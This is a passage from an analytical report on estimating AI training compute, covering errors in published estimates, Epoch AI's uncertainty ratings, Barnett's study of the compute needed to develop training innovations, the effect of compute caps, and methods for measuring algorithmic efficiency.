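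Epoch AI's count also appears to contain an error. The guide calculates the operations in each layer and gets 3.1 × 10^8 per token for running the model. It multiplies this by 3 to include learning, by 25,000 tokens per step, and by 300,000 steps. However, it uses 64 as the width of the inputs to the attention layers, when the actual width is 1,024. Correcting only that value gives a total of about 9.3 × 10^18 operations, which would mean the chips ran at around 40% of their peak.

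The guide's check on the number of parameters doesn't catch the mistake because a second error almost cancels it out. The guide counts a table of word representations three times, but Vaswani and colleagues used one shared table. The check therefore gives 210 million parameters, close to the published 213 million.

Someone who applied the simple formula without reading the paper closely could make a different mistake. Each training step used about 25,000 tokens of the original text and 25,000 of its translation. Applying the formula to all 50,000 tokens and the full parameter count gives 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP. That is roughly double the right answer, because one half of the model processes the original and the other half produces the translation.

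| Calculation for the larger Transformer | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues: chips × time × nearly peak speed | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| The same with 33% utilisation | 7.6 × 10^18 |
| OpenAI's 2018 estimate | 7.7 × 10^18 |
| Epoch AI's operation count | 7.0 × 10^18 |
| That count with the attention width corrected | 9.3 × 10^18 |
| Simple formula with all 50,000 tokens per step | 1.9 × 10^19 |

All these figures describe one training run. Barnett's estimate of 4 × 10^19 FLOP covers the paper's experiments as a whole.

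### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

For many leading closed models, outsiders know neither the hardware nor the size of the model. Epoch AI sometimes estimates their compute from their benchmark scores, a method called imputation. Its researchers use models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, showing how scores rise with compute. They then use the curve to find the compute that matches the closed model's score. They combine results from several benchmarks with what they know about the developer's computing resources. To test the method, they hold back some scores and check whether the estimates still look reasonable.

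Estimates of training compute based on test scores become less precise as scores approach the maximum. Suppose models trained with 10^24 FLOP score 50% on a test and those trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP score 80%. On a standard S-shaped curve through those points, a rise from 80% to 82% increases the estimated compute by about a fifth, while a rise from 95% to 97% more than doubles it. A few badly worded questions could change a score by two percentage points.

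The method also assumes that the closed model's developer gets about as much performance from its compute as the developers of the models used to fit the curve. If the developer trained a model with 10^25 FLOP using methods three times as efficient, the model would score like one trained with 3 × 10^25, and the database would record the higher figure. Anyone who used the database to measure that developer's efficiency would find it average, because the estimate assumed it was. These estimates also lie close to the fitted curve by construction, which makes scores look more predictable from compute than they are.

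If efficiency triples each year, a curve fitted to year-old models will overstate a new model's compute about threefold. This can also distort estimates of how fast compute is growing, because some progress in methods will look like growth in compute. To limit this, Epoch AI based its curves for leading models of 2024 only on models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. That should help, but choosing those models requires judging their efficiency, which is what many users of the data want to measure.

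Epoch AI warns users to exclude imputed values from any study of how benchmark scores relate to compute, and a column in the database marks these values. Excluding them removes the circularity but also drops some of the most capable closed models. This leaves a sample with a larger share of open models, whose developers may use different methods.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Epoch AI gives most models one of three confidence ratings. Each rating is meant to represent a 90% interval, so the true value should fall outside it about one time in ten.

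| Rating | True value probably within | Range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | The developer published everything but utilisation |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 | The number format is also unknown |
| Speculative | a factor of about 30 | 3.3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 | Training time and hardware are mostly guesses |

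These intervals are wide even for the best estimates. If two models are both rated "confident" and their errors are independent, the ratio between their compute figures is uncertain by a factor of nearly five, so a researcher could not safely conclude that one used twice as much compute as the other. These errors affect long-term trends much less, because training compute has grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010.

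The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. Epoch AI cites its GPT-4 estimate, roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as an example of a "speculative" one. Taken literally, that rating implies an interval from about twice the compute of GPT-3 to more than the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. Few experts would consider either extreme plausible. Each rating also reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a low rating doesn't always mean that the compute estimate is unreliable.

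The meaning of the ratings has also changed. In the *Epoch Database Guide*, an older Epoch AI manual, "confident" meant that staff had made no significant assumptions. Epoch AI switched to numerical intervals in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*, which does not mention any review of older ratings.

Developers rarely reveal the true figures later, so it is hard to test whether the intervals are the right size. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two, because hardware and operation-counting estimates had differed by that much for a few papers. But two methods can agree and still be wrong, for example if both leave out part of the training.

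*Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training models on Hugging Face, attributes about 66% of the uncertainty in its results to estimates of compute. This figure adds little independent evidence because it follows almost entirely from the study's assumptions. The study assumes errors of 30% in compute, 20% in hardware and running conditions, and 10% in the emissions from electricity. Squaring these percentages and dividing compute's square by the total gives compute a 64% share before any data are used. An error of 30% is also far smaller than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its best estimates.

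### Models that are hard to count

A mixture-of-experts model has many groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Epoch AI therefore counts only the parameters used for each token, known as active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 6 × 10^25 with all of them. These estimates differ by a factor of 18, and the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between them. The total size of a closed mixture-of-experts model, even if reliably leaked, is therefore not enough to estimate its training compute.

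Number formats can also cause mistakes, as with DeepSeek-V3. Chips generally work faster with shorter numbers, and the Nvidia chips DeepSeek used have about twice the peak speed with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy arithmetic in 8 bits. An outsider who therefore used the 8-bit peak and assumed the usual 30–50% utilisation would estimate 5.7 × 10^24 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. That is roughly two to three times the operation count, because the chips reached only about 17% of their 8-bit peak. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported a week of training on one V100 but no number format. Epoch AI notes that the missing format alone could change the estimate fourfold.

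Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. This keeps the counting simple, but some of the growth in FLOP comes from switching to faster, less precise operations.

Distillation causes larger discrepancies. Suppose a "teacher" model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of text, and a "student" with 8 billion parameters is trained on them. Training the student takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Running the teacher takes two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 17 times as much. Originally training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens would have taken another 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

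The student's training compute could therefore be 5 × 10^22, 8.5 × 10^23 or 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on what the researcher includes. The lowest figure is the usual count, which overstates the student's efficiency. The highest also misleads if the developer built the teacher for other purposes or used it to train several students, because the teacher's training compute would be counted more than once. A reasonable compromise is to include the compute used to generate the text and report the teacher's training separately. Epoch AI's guide has a rule for earlier models that developers build on directly, but none for teachers.

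The compute used for reinforcement learning after pre-training is even harder for outsiders to estimate. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the developer trains it on the attempts that earn a reward, or on all of them with different weights. For example, if a model with 37 billion active parameters makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, and is trained on every attempt, generating the attempts and training on them takes about 4.7 × 10^22 FLOP. With 256 attempts per problem, the total would be 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and an outsider couldn't tell from a description of the finished model how many attempts were used.

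The hardware method works better here if the developer has published the necessary details. A calculation on the forum page for *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) uses this method for AlphaStar, a system that learned to play StarCraft II. It multiplies 12 agents by 44 days, 32 boards of Google chips per agent, a peak of 420 × 10^12 FLOP per second per board and 33% utilisation to get 2 × 10^23 FLOP. For today's language models, the usual utilisation rate of 30–50% may be too high, because chips often spend more time waiting for memory when a model is writing text than when it is learning.

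### Which models get counted

Estimates of how fast compute is growing depend on which models and years researchers include. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's series and argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. A year later, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. For the period OpenAI had studied, they got 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, so the extra years can explain the difference.

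Sevilla and colleagues instead argued that a few companies had begun a separate line of much larger models around 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months, while compute for ordinary models kept doubling every five or six. They first picked out the large models by eye and then set a statistical threshold that gave a similar selection, so their data cannot really confirm that the two groups are distinct. The growth rate is less sensitive to the threshold. Lowering it increased the number of large models from 20 to 32 but lengthened the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

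Individual models can affect the estimated doubling time more when researchers count only those that set a new record for compute, since there were fewer than ten from 2016 to 2022. Sevilla and colleagues write that including AlphaGo Zero and a related system, AlphaGo Master, lengthens the doubling time to a year, but their table gives 8.5 months with the two systems and 7.5 months without them.

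In 2022, a model with more than 1,000 citations could qualify as notable under Epoch AI's criteria, but Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now sets the threshold at 5,000. The database's main page still gives the old number. Models can also qualify if they achieved the best result on a recognised benchmark, have over a million monthly users or are historically significant. A model also qualifies if its training cost exceeds both $1 million and 1% of the most expensive model's.

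These rules could make growth look faster than it was. Citations take years to build up, so a cheap but influential model from 2016 can qualify more easily than a similar one from 2026, while expensive new models can qualify immediately. Sevilla and colleagues expected the opposite bias in their data, because compute for the largest models had been growing more slowly than for the rest. Researchers can check which effect is stronger by recalculating the trend using only models that meet one criterion, such as a benchmark record.

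In July 2026, Epoch AI still defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. By November, it had narrowed the definition to the top five. If the fifth-largest run always used three times as much compute as the tenth, the narrower rule would raise the cut-off threefold without changing its growth rate. If that ratio varied over time, the growth rate would change as well. Anyone comparing a frontier trend published before the change with one published after it needs to recalculate both under the same rule.

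Neither rule solves the problem of models whose training compute is undisclosed. A model with no compute estimate cannot be ranked, so a smaller model with a known figure may count as frontier instead. As more leading developers withhold the details needed for an estimate, the measured frontier could fall further behind the real one.

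## How much compute it takes to develop a new training method

Databases of training compute cover finished models but not the experiments used to develop their training methods. In 2025, Barnett estimated the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations, to find out whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting researchers' compute. He describes his study as the first empirical one of its kind for open frontier models. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours strict limits on AI development.

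### Building the catalogue

Barnett started from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best open models when they came out and whose developers had described the training in detail. Both build on earlier models, so he also read the reports on LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. He listed the methods the developers had used, including some that had only inspired a change, rather than the most cited ones. The list includes new designs for parts of the network, ways of cleaning text, and nine techniques for spreading training over many chips. Many of the 36 methods keep the chips busier or let the model handle longer texts, but don't lower the error a model reaches with a given number of operations.

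For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper and added up the estimates. He also recorded the combined speed of the researchers' hardware. His total for the Transformer, 4 × 10^19 FLOP, includes the variants that Vaswani and colleagues trained for ablation tests, and is four to six times the operation counts for the larger final model. The final model's compute alone excludes most of the experiments in the paper, as well as any that Google never published.

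He must have departed from this rule for innovations that Meta and DeepSeek introduced in their reports on whole models. For example, DeepSeek trained its V3 model to predict more than one token at a time, a technique called multi-token prediction. Barnett puts the compute for DeepSeek's version at 1.74 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to pre-train V3. He therefore seems to have counted the tests of the technique and left out the final run. That is a sensible choice, but he doesn't state it, and another researcher might have chosen differently.

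When a paper gave too little information, Barnett sometimes got figures by writing to its authors. He doesn't identify these figures, so readers can't tell them apart from his own estimates. He left a cell blank if he couldn't work out a value. His appendix gives total operations for all 36 innovations, 27 as numbers and 9 as "negligible". Hardware capacity is missing for 13 of the 36, including all eight from 2024.

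Hardware figures are missing mostly for the largest experiments. Of the 13 innovations without a hardware figure, 12 have a figure for total operations, with a median of about 10^23 FLOP. The median for innovations with both figures is about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 150 times less. One likely reason, which Barnett suggests, is that companies may not want to reveal how much hardware they have.

### How the experiments have grown

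Eight of the nine innovations with negligible FLOP do a mathematically identical calculation faster, and the ninth, SentencePiece, is a tool for dividing text into tokens. Because the eight don't change the result, researchers can test them with a few training steps, though sometimes, as with ZeRO, only on a very large cluster. PTD-P, which like ZeRO splits up training, needed hardware capable of about 479,000 trillion FLOP per second, equal to roughly 480 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

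However, Barnett lists five other mathematically equivalent methods whose experiments took substantial compute. The largest total is 7 × 10^22 FLOP for tensor parallelism, which divides each layer of a network among several chips. It took this much because its developers trained large language models to demonstrate it.

Among the 27 innovations with compute estimates, the total operations used in development grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Over the same period, the performance researchers could buy for a dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. Barnett concludes that cheaper chips can't explain all the growth, so researchers must also have been spending more.

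The growth rate depends partly on the last year of data. A simple regression on the 27 figures in the appendix gives growth of about 2.6 times a year, close to Barnett's result. Leaving out the eight innovations from 2024 lowers the rate to about 2.1, still inside his interval. Seven of those eight came from Meta or DeepSeek, which may reflect how he chose them. A developer can use its own new ideas in a model immediately, while outsiders' ideas take time to spread, so the most recent entries probably overrepresent companies with large clusters.

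The trend also poorly predicts the compute needed to develop any single innovation. Totals for individual innovations range from 2 × 10^18 to 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, a factor of about 200,000. Tensor parallelism, from 2019, took 25 times as much compute as a method that DeepSeek published in 2024 for balancing work among a model's experts.

### Reported, used and required compute

Barnett's totals cover reported compute, meaning the operations behind the experiments in a published paper. The compute researchers used also includes failed runs and early explorations they left out of the paper. The compute required is the least a competent team would have needed to develop the method.

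Suppose a team publishes experiments that took 10^21 FLOP, after using another 4 × 10^21 on ideas that didn't work. The reported compute is 10^21 FLOP, but the compute used is 5 × 10^21. If the team could have reached the same result with 5 × 10^20 by testing smaller models and stopping bad runs early, that is the compute required.

Reported compute is a lower bound on the compute used, apart from errors in the estimates. Barnett points out that it isn't a lower bound on the compute required, because the researchers might have been able to get the same result with less. Compute used is the right measure for studying how much companies spend on research, but predicting what a compute cap would prevent depends on the compute required, which nobody can determine from a paper.

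The compute needed also depends on what a team already knows. A team that has read about a successful method may need only a single run to confirm it. A compute cap on one country's researchers would therefore be less effective than the same cap worldwide, as long as researchers elsewhere kept publishing.

Barnett proposes interviewing researchers to find out how much compute they use for each unit they report. Until someone does, the best evidence on unreported experiments comes from company finances.

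### How companies divide their compute

Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used about a tenth of its 2024 R&D compute spending for final training runs relies on leaked accounts and a good deal of guesswork. According to Epoch AI, press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024 gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Some of the figures were projections because the year wasn't over. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading the research cost over two years, so it put the full research cost at $2 billion and total R&D compute spending at $5 billion. Final runs would account for about 12% of R&D compute spending if the research cost covered only one year, and about 8% if it covered three.

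The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion would be about a quarter of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released about three months later. Denain and Wu took most of the training compute figures from Epoch AI's database and converted compute into dollars using assumed ranges for utilisation and rental prices.

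| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median of $18 million, which is about 40% of what MiniMax spent on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending leaves out the cost of hardware it owns.

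Converting compute into dollars adds more uncertainty. Denain and Wu put chip utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. Using the middle of the lower range instead of the middle of the higher one would make the estimated cost of that part of training about three times as high.

Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier, which can copy what works, to devote a larger share of their spending to final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and they reasonably draw no firm conclusion from three companies. The finding that final runs take a minority of spending is much better supported, because it holds for all three companies despite large differences in size.

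These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations could be quite different. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone fixes a failed job, whereas engineers work hard to keep them busy during a final run. If a dollar bought half as many operations in experiments as in final runs, final runs with 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the operations.

Multiplying Barnett's figures by ten would also not correct them for unreported experiments, because the remaining 90% of OpenAI's R&D spending covers synthetic data and unreleased models as well as tests of new methods. The correction would require comparing all the tests of one method with the published ones, whereas this ratio compares a company's entire research programme with its finished models. The company figures make it plausible that a lot of experimentation goes unreported, but they don't show how much.

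Research compute can rise even when the final training run uses less, so someone who tracks only final runs can miss the increase. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

More recent disclosures separate R&D from inference (running models for users), but don't divide R&D between experiments and final runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference. Epoch AI also estimates from press reports that Anthropic's compute that year cost $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, which puts R&D at about 60% of the total.

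Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing has more recent numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. After allowing for free users, the outlet estimates that at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, up from about 50% a year earlier. The filing doesn't show how Anthropic splits its compute between training and research, and the 66% would also include staff using Claude for everyday work, so it isn't a measure of how much went to experiments.

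The two companies are also hard to compare because they differ in whether they paid for the compute used when partners sold their models through the cloud. Anthropic pays for the compute that its customers use on Amazon's cloud, for instance. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for compute in similar arrangements, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI's inference bill was therefore smaller than it would have been under Anthropic's arrangements, which makes its R&D share look larger.

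Research compute has almost certainly grown, whatever its exact share of total compute. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Whether compute caps would slow research

Barnett considers a FLOP cap, which would limit how many operations a company or researcher could use in a given period, and a hardware cap, which would limit the combined speed of the chips they could own. By his count, about half of the 36 innovations would have fit under a FLOP cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which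 probably have enough chips already.

These caps are very strict. Training GPT-2 took an estimated 2 × 10^21 FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek achieved when pre-training V3, that would take about 1,600 chip-hours and cost roughly $3,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

Of the 36 innovations, 21 fit under a cap of 2 × 10^21 FLOP, nine of them because they used negligible FLOP. The share that fit fell sharply over time, from 17 of the 22 innovations from before 2023 to 4 of the 14 from 2023 and 2024. None of the eight from 2024 fit. If Barnett had studied only recent methods, he would have found that this cap ruled out most of them.

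The true requirements could be higher or lower than the published experiments suggest, so the table shows how many innovations would fit if every non-negligible figure were ten times too low or ten times too high.

| Compute required for each innovation | Before 2023 (22 innovations) | 2023–2024 (14 innovations) | All 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Barnett estimates | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| Ten times as much | 13 | 2 | 15 |
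| A tenth as much | 19 | 6 | 25 |

Leaving out failed runs makes caps look weaker than they would be, because a team that doesn't yet know the answer can't avoid every failure. Ignoring researchers' ability to use less compute has the opposite effect. Barnett expects that researchers would run smaller experiments, give up on bad ideas sooner and look for methods that need less compute if compute were scarce. Neither correction changes the result much for recent innovations. Even if researchers could have managed with a tenth of the compute, 8 of the 14 would still have exceeded the cap.

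DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about what researchers could do under a limit as strict as the GPT-2 cap. Epoch AI notes that companies with few chips find it harder to run experiments but can partly make up for it by using their compute more efficiently, and DeepSeek is the usual example. Although DeepSeek had less compute than OpenAI, four of its five innovations in Barnett's catalogue took more than 8 × 10^22 FLOP each, over 40 times the cap.

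#### Budgets that renew over time

Researchers could get around some caps by taking longer. With a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, one of Barnett's examples, a team could reproduce the published experiments for any one of 25 innovations in less than a year if it spent its whole budget on that innovation. Each of the other 11 would take more than five years.

The hardware cap allows much more compute than the FLOP cap, even though about half of the innovations fit under each. Eight H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 10^23 FLOP, or 50 times GPT-2's training compute. That would be enough for the published experiments behind 20 of the 27 innovations with a compute estimate, if the models fit in the chips' memory. The hardware cap would mainly obstruct methods that have to be tested on a large cluster, because running eight chips for longer doesn't help with those.

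The count for this cap is unreliable because some hardware figures are missing. Only 23 of the 36 innovations have a figure, and 13 or 14 of those fit under eight H100s, depending on how one converts a borderline case. The share of all 36 that fit could be anywhere from 36% to 75%, depending on the 13 without figures. The true share is probably in the lower part of that range, because the missing figures mostly belong to the largest experiments. Leaving them out therefore makes the cap look weaker.

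#### Whether losing half the innovations would matter

Losing about half the innovations could cause a slowdown that many people would call dramatic, though Barnett does not consider it dramatic. If efficiency triples every year and each innovation contributes equally, losing half of them would reduce growth to a factor of 1.7 a year. After five years, efficiency would have risen 16-fold instead of 243-fold.

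Some innovations contribute more than others, and Barnett leaves measuring their compute-equivalent gains to future work. The Transformer falls well under the GPT-2 cap, but the work on Chinchilla, which led developers to train smaller models on more data, took about 50 times as much compute as the cap allows. Progress would slow by much less than half if the cap excluded mostly minor innovations, and by more if it excluded the important ones or methods whose benefits appear only at large scale.

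#### Earlier work and later validation

Barnett counts the compute used for the paper that introduced a method but not for the earlier research it built on. DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction followed a 2024 paper from Meta whose experiments took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, the largest total in the catalogue. A compute cap that prevented Meta's work might also have prevented DeepSeek's, even if DeepSeek's own experiments were small. Leaving out earlier research therefore makes caps look less effective, though less so when that research was split among many groups that could each have stayed under the cap.

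Developers also have to check that a method still works in larger models, and the original paper often doesn't include such a test. For example, the original experiments on fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to fill a gap in a text, took 6.55 × 10^22 FLOP, while DeepSeek's later validation, which Barnett lists as a separate innovation, took 8.64 × 10^22. Leaving out most validation also makes caps look less effective. This omission matters less if the cap also prevents large final runs, because developers who can train only small models don't need to know what works in large ones.

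#### Inventions inside closed companies

The catalogue can't include methods that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop but never publish. Barnett notes that these methods could have different compute requirements. The requirements are probably higher on average, since these companies have much more hardware to experiment with. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.2 million), which is about 3,600 times the capacity of the largest cluster in Barnett's catalogue. If closed companies' methods do need more compute, leaving them out makes caps look weaker than they are. But these companies may also use more compute than their methods need, since with plenty of chips they have little reason to find the minimum.

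Barnett's projections also suggest that caps would have more effect in the future. If his trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will require about 1,000 H100s and, unless its FLOP is negligible, about 10^24 FLOP. He thinks progress might slow under caps at those levels, which are 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. The hardware projection is especially uncertain because it extends a trend whose last data point is from November 2023.

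#### Post-training methods

Barnett's catalogue leaves out post-training methods, and he suggests adding them, including those behind DeepSeek-R1 and Tülu 3, an open set of post-training recipes. When post-training used a tiny fraction of a model's compute, experiments on it probably needed less compute too. Including these methods would then have raised the share of innovations that fit under a compute cap, so leaving them out made caps look more restrictive. Barnett warns that this may change as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

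DeepSeek's R1 suggests that it has already begun to. Turning V3 into R1 reportedly cost $294,000, which would buy about 147,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour. At the 5–20% utilisation in Denain and Wu's main text, those chips would have performed roughly 3 × 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, or 13 to 50 times the GPT-2 cap. This estimate covers producing the model but excludes failed experiments. DeepSeek might have been able to demonstrate the method on a much smaller model, but it would not have known in advance whether it would also work on V3.

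## Measuring algorithmic efficiency from released models

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much less compute it took to train a model to classify images as accurately as AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. They rebuilt popular open-source models and found that the compute required had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Translation seemed to improve faster. According to a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, Hernandez and Brown also found that a 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 system to translate equally well, a nearly fourfold reduction each year.

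Few researchers can afford to retrain today's leading models, so most have since relied on records of models that developers have released. Some track the least training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability over time, while others fit a formula that relates performance to compute and time. Their central estimates of the gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3x to almost 60x a year.

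### The cheapest model at a fixed level

A researcher using the fixed-level method picks a benchmark score and lists the models that reached it. The researcher keeps the first model and each later one that used less compute than all those before it, then fits a straight line to their compute over time, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

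Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did this with Epoch AI's compute figures and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He fitted a line for each of 12 minimum scores, from 5 to 60. The median fall was 16-fold a year. He also calculated an average that gave more weight to scores with many record-setters and none to the three highest, and it came to 57-fold. Half of his lines show how much the results vary:

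| Minimum score | Models that reached it | Record-setters | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70x |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6x |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210x |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5x |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1x |

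Scores of 40 and 45 represent similar abilities, and the two lines cover almost the same months, yet one rate is about 1,800 times the other. Removing the score of 45 lowers the weighted average from 57x to about 25x but leaves the median at 16x, so the median is the better summary of these data.

Scher tested how much each line depended on single models by leaving them out one at a time. For a minimum score of 10, leaving out one model reduced the rate from 70x to 1.15x a year, and leaving out another raised it to about 10,000,000x. Lines with more record-setters usually changed less. But the 12 lines share many of their models, so they contain much less information than 12 separate measurements would. GPT-4 is the first model on four of the lines, and five lines end on the same day in September 2025.

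Calculated rates of efficiency improvement are most extreme when the models compared were released close together. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and the two performed similarly although GPT-5 had used about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, over a year. Ho and colleagues give this example as a warning in their 2025 study. OpenAI was probably already using compute more efficiently than xAI; a fivefold improvement in methods within a month is much less likely. If the same two models had come out two years apart, the calculated rate would have been 2.2x a year.

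In the same study, Ho and colleagues applied the fixed-level method to their own capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.6 and GPT-5 about 2.65. They grouped models into ten overlapping ranges, each 0.3 units wide and containing 6 to 12 models. The estimated yearly fall in compute varied across the ranges from 2x to 400x, with a median of 10x. It was 300x for models scoring from 1.3 to 1.6 and 10x for those scoring from 1.4 to 1.7. Moving the boundaries by 0.1 units, which the leading models gain in about two months, therefore changed the estimate 30-fold.

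Image recognition has the same problem. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how long the compute requirement took to halve at different levels of accuracy. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60% accuracy (slightly below AlexNet's level), 5.4 months at 84%, and 0.67 months at 88% (around the best that recent models had achieved). Because these figures imply yearly efficiency gains ranging from 2.9x to about 250,000x, Erdil and Besiroglu preferred to fit one statistical model to all the data, which gave a halving time of about nine months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of that work, attributes roughly 45% of progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

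Scher's rate also covers only what he calls catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls after someone first achieves it. Forecasters often want to know instead how much the best models would improve if compute stopped growing. Catch-up may well be faster, because followers know the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's outputs. A high catch-up rate matters to governments worried about who will soon be able to build a dangerous model, but it doesn't mean the leaders are advancing at the same speed.

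### How errors in compute affect the rate

Even when models are years apart, errors in their compute figures leave a lot of room for doubt. Suppose the compute needed for some capability falls from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP in two years. That is a 100-fold fall, or 10x a year. Now suppose each figure has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, as Epoch AI intends for estimates it rates "likely". If the errors are independent, the error in the ratio, measured in powers of ten, is:

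√(1² + 1²) = 1.41

The true fall is therefore probably between 10^0.59 and 10^3.41, or about 2x to 51x a year over two years. If both figures were accurate to within a factor of three, the range would narrow to about 5x to 22x. Measuring over four years would also narrow it, to about 4x to 23x with tenfold errors and the same rate of progress.

Using more than two models reduces random error, but the fixed-level method is also biased. It selects the models with the lowest compute estimates, and some of those estimates are low only because they are wrong. If 20 equally capable models all took the same compute, and each estimate were uncertain by a factor of ten, the lowest estimate would typically be more than ten times too low. A line drawn to it from the first model would show progress where there had been none. The chance of such an error increases as developers release more models.

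This happened to Scher, whose early versions of the analysis gave rates of around 200x a year, partly because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for two small models, one from Alibaba and one from Cohere. He corrected both figures and checked other models that strongly affected the lines. But an error too small to look suspicious, such as a figure that is three times too low, could easily go unnoticed.

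### Adding time to a scaling law

Researchers can use many more models if they don't require them to have the same capability. In 2024, Ho and colleagues started from the scaling law introduced earlier, in which a model's error L depends on its number of parameters N and amount of training data D. They let both parts of the error shrink as methods improve:

L = E + (a/N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (b/D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

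Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants p and q describe how quickly the two parts of the error would shrink if developers kept model size and the amount of data the same.

One year of progress multiplies the parameter part of the error by e^(−p). A developer could get the same reduction with old methods by using e^(p/α) times as many parameters. In the same way, a year of progress is worth e^(q/β) times as much data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so the yearly gain in efficiency is the product of the two:

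yearly gain = e^(p/α) × e^(q/β) = e^(p/α + q/β)

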